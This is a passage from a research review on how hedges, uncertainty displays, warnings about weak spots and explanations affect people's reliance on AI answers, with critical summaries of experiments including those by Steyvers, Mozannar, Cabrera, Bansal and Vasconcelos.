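People respond much more strongly to some verbal hedges than they did to the indicators in Warren and colleagues' experiment. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
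| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

The percentages are rough. They are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses. Still, readers seem to hear a large difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain". That is a problem if chatbots don't use such phrases consistently. Liu and Cohan found in tests that a model's choice of hedge reveals little about its internal confidence.

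Hedges may also work better in the first person. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers to medical questions. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Perhaps readers took the first phrase as doubt about the particular answer and the second as a remark about medicine in general. The usefulness of the first phrase also depends on how many right answers people reject because of it.

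Most chatbot answers have no such opening, so readers have to judge them by the rest of the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. Participants read answers from three older language models, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

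In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording and length of the explanations. People gave their lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and their highest after "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore lose some of its effect.

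The researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they later analyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

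Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Honest hedges helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they had no better answers of their own, like Doctor B in the theory section, whose own judgement was no help when the tool was unsure. People who could look the answer up might have benefited more.

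### Placing hedges on the right answers

Whether a hedge helps people pick out errors depends on which answers it accompanies. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* by keeping the hedge's wording the same and changing only where it appeared.

Their task was a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one. The person normally can't see the AI's board, and the AI often just repeats the instruction. In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the person's point of view and chose whether to accept each placement. The AI had placed the right piece about 36% of the time.

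| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was most uncertain | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
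| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description didn't make the AI sound any less confident, but it helped considerably because people could compare the piece they had asked for with the one the AI had placed.

Adding hedges to known errors lowered acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points and of right ones by only 5. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real product could do.

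The fourth version, the realistic one, did no better than the description alone. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. The misplaced hedges also made participants less likely to accept correct placements. Only 49% of responses accepted these placements with a hedge, compared with 87% when other participants saw the same placements without one.

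A hedge can help people single out wrong answers, but only if the system's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones well. When it separates them poorly, the same words mostly make people reject more answers, both right and wrong. The participants were judging recordings, so they couldn't ask the AI a question or describe the piece again, as they could have if they had been solving the puzzle with it.

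### Highlighting words and scoring reasoning steps

A single score for a long answer can't show which part is doubtful, so some designers mark individual words or steps instead. Villavicencio and colleagues compared these approaches with 192 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right on four of the eight. Participants could open the links in its answer or search the web before deciding.

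One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the chatbot's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw the answer with a darker red background on words that the model had been less likely to generate.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
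|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading raised agreement with the chatbot by about six points, the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so shading didn't make people more selective. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more trustworthy by comparison. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

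Scores on reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but they reduced checking. People who saw these scores clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper's text and its main table give different figures for several measures. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, although the chatbot had scored its own reasoning.

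People with step scores targeted their remaining checks better, checking more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The better targeting didn't make answers more accurate, partly because checking difficult medical facts often fails. One participant described carefully verifying answers through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

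The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the three displays also differed in other ways. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model, and shaded text looks very different from a diagram. The researchers also left the scores uncorrected, as a real chatbot might, so better-calibrated scores could produce different results.

### Disclaimers and unstated answers

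The simplest message is a fixed reminder that the system can be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a reminder with two more elaborate methods in an experiment with 400 online workers. Each worker answered two difficult logic questions from an American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After a first attempt, they saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and they could then change their answer. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

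One group got the advice with a reminder to verify it. Another saw improbable words highlighted in pink or red. A third got advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending. The fourth group got ordinary advice.

On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting or had to work out the answer followed wrong advice less often. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, with people following more of the right advice and less of the wrong. None of the methods significantly improved final accuracy. Across all groups, 46% of final answers were right. People would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

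The disclaimer's success is hard to explain, because the disclaimer appeared on good and bad advice alike. It may have prompted people to reread the argument and notice a flaw. The result could also be due to chance, since it rests on two questions and is the only success among several comparisons. On the jar estimates, the disclaimer made people move less towards the AI's number, but neither it nor the other methods made them more selective.

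Other experiments give little reason to expect such reminders to have much effect. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the messages they examined. In one study they cover, a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Skitka's students likewise ignored the word "Verify" beside every directive. Bo and colleagues themselves expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect with repetition and think it may suit new or occasional users best.

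People who had to work out the answer themselves spent significantly more time on the advice, and on the jar estimates they were also more likely to ignore advice that would have helped them. Some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing.

Highlighting made people more hesitant to follow advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but it raised agreement in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. This may be because Bo and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer first, so they could keep that answer when the advice looked doubtful. Neither experiment found that highlighting made people significantly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

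### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives people a list of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested these lists and found that people made better decisions with them than with another kind of list that contained the right answer equally often.

Unlike a hedge, a list of possible answers helps users by supplying alternatives and ruling out most other options. Someone who doubts a single answer has to find an alternative themselves, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants usually failed to do.

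But a list doesn't show which of its items is most likely, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. The X-ray tool that listed "pneumonia or heart failure" when their probabilities were 62% and 25% would show the same list if they were 41% and 39%, even though a doctor might reasonably start treating pneumonia in the first case and order another test in the second.

An ideal decision-maker could partly make up for this by knowing how often each diagnosis is right when a given list appears, but few doctors would have such a record for every possible list. The designer could instead show the probabilities beside the diagnoses, though the doctor would then depend on them being accurate, which the conformal guarantee doesn't ensure.

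## Experiments on telling users where the system tends to fail

In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment, hedges worked best when the researchers put them on placements they knew were wrong. The makers of a real product can't do that for new cases, but they can test the system on old cases with known answers and tell users which kinds of case it often gets wrong. These warnings don't depend on the system's own confidence.

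*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) argues that developers can't always easily fix a weakness they know about, because nobody can correct a neural network line by line like ordinary software. Developers interviewed for an earlier study said that fixing one problem could make the system fail in some unrelated way. The training data needed for a fix can also be expensive or hard to find, for example recordings of many different accents. A warning can help users until the developers have a better system.

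### Finding weak spots and putting them into words

The simplest method is to group test cases by their labels and compare the system's accuracy across the groups. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, did this for an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. It was right on 78% of the photographs overall, 83% of those without cars and 75% of those taken in daytime or overcast weather. Differences this small can arise by chance. If developers compare 100 categories that don't really differ from the average, about five will pass the usual test of significance. Mozannar and colleagues didn't correct for this, because many of the differences they found might then no longer have been significant.

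Low accuracy is also not enough reason to ignore the system, because the user may be even less accurate on the same cases. And if a doctor already ignores an X-ray tool on blurred images, a warning about those images won't change the doctor's decisions.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, IntegrAI, that looks for groups of cases on which people should change how they use the AI. It needs cases with known answers, people's own answers to them, and a record of when people used the AI's answer. It then works as follows:

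1. Convert each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. For photographs, Mozannar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text together, so a photograph of a highway at night lands near the words "highway at night".
2. Search for a region, meaning a central point and everything within a certain distance of it, where people would gain most from one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". The gain is the number of errors people make with their present habits minus the number they would make by following the advice.
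3. Keep the region only if people could learn something from it. In one set of tests, it had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and the advice had to suit at least 80% of them.
4. Search for the next region, taking into account the advice already given.
5. Have a language model describe each region in words.

Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 photographs of highways at night and get 70 right, while the AI gets 85 right. Following advice to use the AI there would give them 15 more correct answers, so it is worth teaching users about this region even though it is one of the AI's strengths.

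In the last step, the language model reads captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, then writes a short description that separates them. The algorithm compares this description with the embeddings and picks two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model then writes a new description with these cases added. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what isn't in a picture. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model began to contrast the region with busy streets, and a round later it wrote "uncongested highway".

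Mozannar and colleagues tested the search by simulating an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses. They scored how well the regions it found matched these, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. None of the three rival methods scored above 0.11, so no method came close to recovering the simulated weaknesses.

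Advice based on regions like these can still be useful. In another test, following the advice for ten regions reduced a simulated person's error rate on road photographs from 20% to 17.8%. But a region that doesn't match any natural category is hard to describe, and users can't apply advice about a region they can't recognise.

### Lessons before the task

IntegrAI's users learn the regions in short lessons. In each lesson, they see a case from the region with the AI's answer, judge it, and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons in which they answered wrongly. Research by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, gives some reason to teach with examples. It found that the accuracy that people observed affected their acceptance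 of an AI's answers more than the AI's stated confidence did.

The software can also recognise when a new case falls in a region and show the advice beside it. Mozannar and colleagues tested these recommendations and the lessons, separately and together. In one study, groups of 50 online workers looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

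| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI without people | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (5.2 in the paper's introduction), the only significant improvement over having the AI without lessons. People who took the lessons used the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% without lessons.

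It isn't clear what people learned from IntegrAI's lessons. One of the ten descriptions was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Another group got practice and feedback on cases from a rival method's regions, but no descriptions or advice, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this group didn't do significantly better than people without lessons, and take this as evidence that IntegrAI's lessons gave people more than familiarity with the task. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so practice and feedback may explain much of the gain.

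Everyone who used the AI, with or without lessons, also saw a card listing its accuracy on several categories. The AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. Participants couldn't tell which figure applied to a photograph, because their task was to decide whether it contained a traffic light. They could have worked out that the AI missed lights more often than it reported ones that weren't there, and so doubted a "no" more than a "yes", but this would have been easier if the card had included that information.

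The descriptions for the exam questions were much clearer, such as "Mathematical and quantitative questions", yet the lessons made no difference. Recommendations without lessons were associated with a drop of about 5 points in accuracy and about 6 extra seconds per question, though the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). People got only 53% of these questions right on their own, so those who ignored GPT-3.5 often had no better answer. Mozannar and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, which may already have warned people.

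### Warnings beside individual cases

Cabrera and colleagues skipped the lessons and put a warning beside each case it applied to. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks, with 25 people in each group. For each task, one group worked without AI, another had an AI, and a third had the AI and the warnings. Everyone judged 30 cases, of which 20 were ordinary and ten belonged to two weak spots:

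| Task | Weak spot where the AI was 40% accurate | Weak spot where the AI was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identifying birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers simulated the AI so that every participant saw the same number of errors. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in the first weak spot and one of the five in the second, which is 73% overall. The researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

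People with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds. But they weren't significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks than people who had the same AI without warnings. So the experiment doesn't show that the warnings themselves raised overall accuracy, although with groups of 25 it could have missed a modest benefit. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without AI and could correct the AI without being warned.

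The woodpecker task provides the best evidence that the warnings help. People could tell the two species apart fairly well without AI, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, and recovered when they also saw the warnings. For the birds and satellite images, the warnings showed how often the AI confused the two classes, so anyone who doubted the answer "red-bellied" knew which other answer to consider.

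For the reviews, the warnings stated only the AI's accuracy and had no detectable effect on the cases where they appeared. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI. But a review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the answers that had no warning and reversed the rest would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%, without reading the reviews. The participants with warnings scored below the AI's 73%. In practice, developers who found such a weak spot would have the software reverse the answer.

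The warnings made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. The participants were crowd workers with little at stake. Cabrera and colleagues think experts might notice the AI's failures more often on their own, in which case warnings would add less.

### Cases without a warning

Some of the improvement came from the 20 ordinary cases, which had no warnings. Compared with people without the AI, people with it were about 13 points more accurate on ordinary reviews, and people who also had warnings were about 20 points more accurate. The AI was right on 95% of these cases, so the extra accuracy probably came from following it more often. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the warnings made the AI's errors seem confined to a few predictable groups, and so made it seem more reliable elsewhere. This is plausible,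 but the difference of about 7 points between the two groups with AI was not significant.

In Meyer's terms, people may have relied more on the absence of a warning. That was sensible in this experiment because the researchers had put nearly all the AI's errors in the two weak spots they warned about, but the makers of a real product can warn only about weak spots they have found.

Suppose an X-ray tool often fails on blurred images and on images of children, but its makers know only about the blur. Without warnings, the doctor rechecks half of all images. After a warning about blur, the doctor rechecks 90% of blurred images and 30% of the rest. If every recheck reveals any error, these are the errors the doctor misses:

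| Images | Tool's errors | Missed without the warning | Missed with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 of children | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| 800 others | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The doctor does 140 fewer rechecks and misses the same number of errors overall, but errors on children's images become more likely to get through. Cabrera and colleagues could not test whether people would behave like this, because their experiment had no undiscovered weak spots. A hospital could reduce the risk by continuing to recheck a random sample of images that carry no warning, which might also reveal the problem with children's images.

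### Reliability cards for chatbots

Users may not adjust when a chatbot is good at one task and bad at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task, but people carried their beliefs about its accuracy from one task to the next.

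One remedy is to show users a separate reliability card for each task. *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) tested this with 917 people, who worked on 12 planning and organising problems with a chatbot. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, the cards made people's estimates more accurate and reduced their overconfidence. Showing people contrasting replies from the chatbot had the same benefits. Neither method was shown to improve how well people solved the problems.

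People's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better across all answers, but the experiment did not establish an improvement among answers to the same problem. This could happen if the cards showed people which problems were difficult but not whether a particular answer was right. Any warning that a system tends to fail on a certain kind of problem has this limitation, because it appears on both right and wrong answers to those problems.

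### Recognising the weak spot and having a better answer

Users can act on a description only if they can recognise the cases it covers. In earlier work by Mozannar and two colleagues, participants saw examples of an AI's weak spots and then wrote their own descriptions of them. Only half described them correctly, and that half did significantly better on the task than the rest. More capable participants may have been better at both the descriptions and the task, but the result fits a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people worked best with systems whose errors were predictable and simple to define. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions of only the most common or serious failures, because people start to ignore messages they see all the time.

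Users who reject an AI's answer also need a better one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 76 difficult questions that an AI had answered wrongly. Participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time. Even if a warning had persuaded everyone to reject the suggestions, most of their answers would probably still have been wrong. People may sense that they lack a better answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who are unsure of their own answer may keep relying on an assistant even after learning that it has been wrong repeatedly.

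Telling users where a system tends to fail is more likely to help when they are good at what it does badly. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance when operators had to control a changing process. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites this work and argues that such guidance should be particularly useful when people and AI excel at different kinds of cases. The woodpeckers were such a case, since people could already tell them apart and only needed a reason to ignore the AI.

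## Experiments on explanations

An explanation comes with one particular answer, so it could help people catch a mistake that isn't covered by general warnings about the kinds of cases a system handles badly. But it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and experiments have found both effects.

### When explanations make all advice more convincing

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in eight of these experiments, the AI alone did better than people did with its help. The explanations may have worked simply by persuading people to accept more answers from a system that was better than they were.

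To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighting on the most influential words for reviews and a written justification for logic questions. Human experts wrote some of the explanations.

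People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. But they did not do significantly better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Suppose, for example, that an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation raises acceptance of its right answers from 85% to 90% and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The four extra right answers people accept are offset by four extra wrong ones. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would see no change, although people now accept 12 wrong answers instead of 8.

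In a pilot study with beer reviews, overreliance increased less when the AI highlighted words supporting both possible answers than when it highlighted words supporting only one. If a review starts with praise and ends with criticism, someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading too soon. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried a version that highlighted both sides only when the AI was unsure. This version didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

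### Reassurance without understanding

People may be responding to the mere presence of an explanation. In the hotel-review experiment described in the theory section, highlighting random words helped nearly as much as highlighting the influential ones. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research in which people trusted inaccurate systems even when the explanations were nonsensical.

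Their own experiment is more worrying, because the explanations contained clues to the errors. They asked 218 people to read the CVs of six applicants for a clerical job and rate how suitable each one was, from 0 to 100%. Each CV came with an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five things, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were wrong too. One counted English skills and grades against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English and above-average grades.

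Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have noticed the mistake. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. For accurate scores, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

The participants were still paying some attention, since across both groups their ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. Perhaps a chart made some of them think the algorithm had noticed a flaw that they had missed. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that the charts would expose errors and found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating. About 40% of the participants had experience of recruiting.

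Professional training may not be enough protection. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased diagnostic model.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the helpful and harmful effects of the same explanation. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its advice was right. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

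A statistical model of these ratings gave the following estimates for how clearer reasoning was related to giving up a right answer for a wrong one:

| Path | Estimated effect on adopting false advice |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

People who found the AI's reasoning clear were less likely to adopt false advice than others who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and people who did so adopted more false advice.

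This fits Hunsicker and colleagues' result, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. Participants gave their ratings at the end, so some may have called the AI competent because they had followed it, rather than followed it because they thought it was competent. The direct comparison shows a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.105 between seeing explanations and adopting false advice. With 200 people, the correlation would have to be about 0.14 to be statistically significant.

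### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check the AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check.

Take an invented example in which someone earns a bonus for finding the way out of a maze. An AI proposes an exit and is right 80% of the time. The person values their time at 12 cents a minute, always solves the maze correctly if they try, and always spots an error if they check. If a check reveals an error, they solve the maze themselves. Tracing a highlighted path takes five seconds, and following a written description of the path takes 40. Here is what each choice is worth on average, in cents, after subtracting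 the value of the time spent:

| Choice | Easy maze (10 seconds to solve), 20-cent bonus | Hard maze (60 seconds to solve), 20-cent bonus | Hard maze, $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| Solve the maze alone | 18 | 8 | 88 |
| Check the highlighted path | 18.6 | 16.6 | 96.6 |
| Check the written description | 11.6 | 9.6 | 89.6 |

On the easy maze, an explanation can't reduce overreliance, because even without one, people do better by solving the maze themselves than by accepting the AI's answer. On the hard maze with a small bonus, they do better by accepting the answer without checking it, unless the explanation is a highlighted path. With a $1 bonus, even the slow written description is worth checking.

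Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with mazes and a simulated AI:

- **Difficulty of the task (340 people).** On easy mazes, people relied on wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance.
- **Ease of checking (340 and 286 people).** In two experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand.
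- **Reward (114 people).** Overreliance fell as the payment for a right answer rose.
- **Value of the explanation (76 people).** People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

Many of the earlier explanations may have failed because checking them was as hard as doing the task. A written justification for a reading-comprehension answer takes about as long to check as the question takes to answer. In another experiment, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the estimate, users had to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is no easier than judging the whole meal.

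Mazes are an unusually favourable test because a path that crosses a wall is obviously wrong, while errors in explanations of a medical diagnosis or a hiring score are rarely as easy to see. The account also concerns what is worthwhile for the user, but a mistake may harm someone else. A crowd worker loses a few cents by accepting a wrong answer, and a busy recruiter may lose nothing when a good applicant goes elsewhere.

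### Factory workers and radiologists

Apart from the maze experiments, the best results come from studies of people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment at a Siemens factory and another with radiologists.

At the factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, along with a reference image of a faultless product, as they would in their normal work. Half also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the AI had apparently found a defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, again with a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

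Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on defective and faultless items, or on images with and without lesions:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
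| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory experiment, heatmaps made workers better both at following the AI's correct predictions and at overruling its wrong ones. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without them. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists also improved, because they followed the AI's correct predictions more often. They were no better at catching its errors and, if anything, overruled fewer of its wrong predictions. They found the same share of lesions with heatmaps as without (90.4%) and reported fewer that weren't there, which can spare patients needless tests. But the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the radiologists who saw only its score, so anything that made them agree with it more might have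 helped in the same way.

A coloured patch is easier to check in the factory than in radiology. A factory worker can look at the same spot on the reference image and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion, which was the original question. Senoner and colleagues didn't test this difference directly, and the factory sample came from a single shift, but the difference is what the cost-benefit account would predict.

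### Sources, contradictions and similar cases

Most chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, without a reference image to compare them with. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of such answers help people. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using stored answers from an imaginary chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

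Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Both explanations and sources made people feel more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, a chatbot might deny that Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. A contradiction is easy to notice because the reader needs only the answer. However, the contradictions arose naturally, and three questions are too few to rule out that some other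 difference between these questions and the rest explains the result.

It isn't clear why the sources worked, since people clicked on them only 22–28% of the time (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). The researchers had also vetted the sources for quality. Real chatbots sometimes cite inaccurate or invented sources, so their links may help less.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and showed its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal the two documents it had used, then either accept its verdict or call for more research. One group got no further explanation, another got reasons for the verdict, and a third got reasons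 for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| What participants saw | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Also reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Also reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. The researchers had expected explanations that gave reasons for the AI's uncertainty to work better, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing. Their confusion is understandable, since one explanation listed a passage that made the AI more certain the windmill claim was false, followed by two that made it less certain.

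Far fewer people opened every document when they were given an explanation. Similarly, people in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment clicked fewer links when they saw scores for each reasoning step. Checking less did no measurable harm in the experiment on explanations, perhaps because the explanations summarised or quoted the documents and one document was often enough. The researchers had also edited the explanations for quality. People who skip the evidence would be worse off with a chatbot that misquotes it.

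Even with explanations, over half the participants opened everything, a far higher share than usually click on a chatbot's links. This was probably partly because the text was one click away on the same screen, and partly because participants had little to do except assess an AI's verdicts.

Another way to bring in outside evidence is to show how the AI did on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 26 people thought aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. When the AI listed how much each feature had contributed to its prediction, people relied more on its wrong predictions and made no better decisions than they did without AI. Showing them two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer, reduced overreliance, and people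 working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

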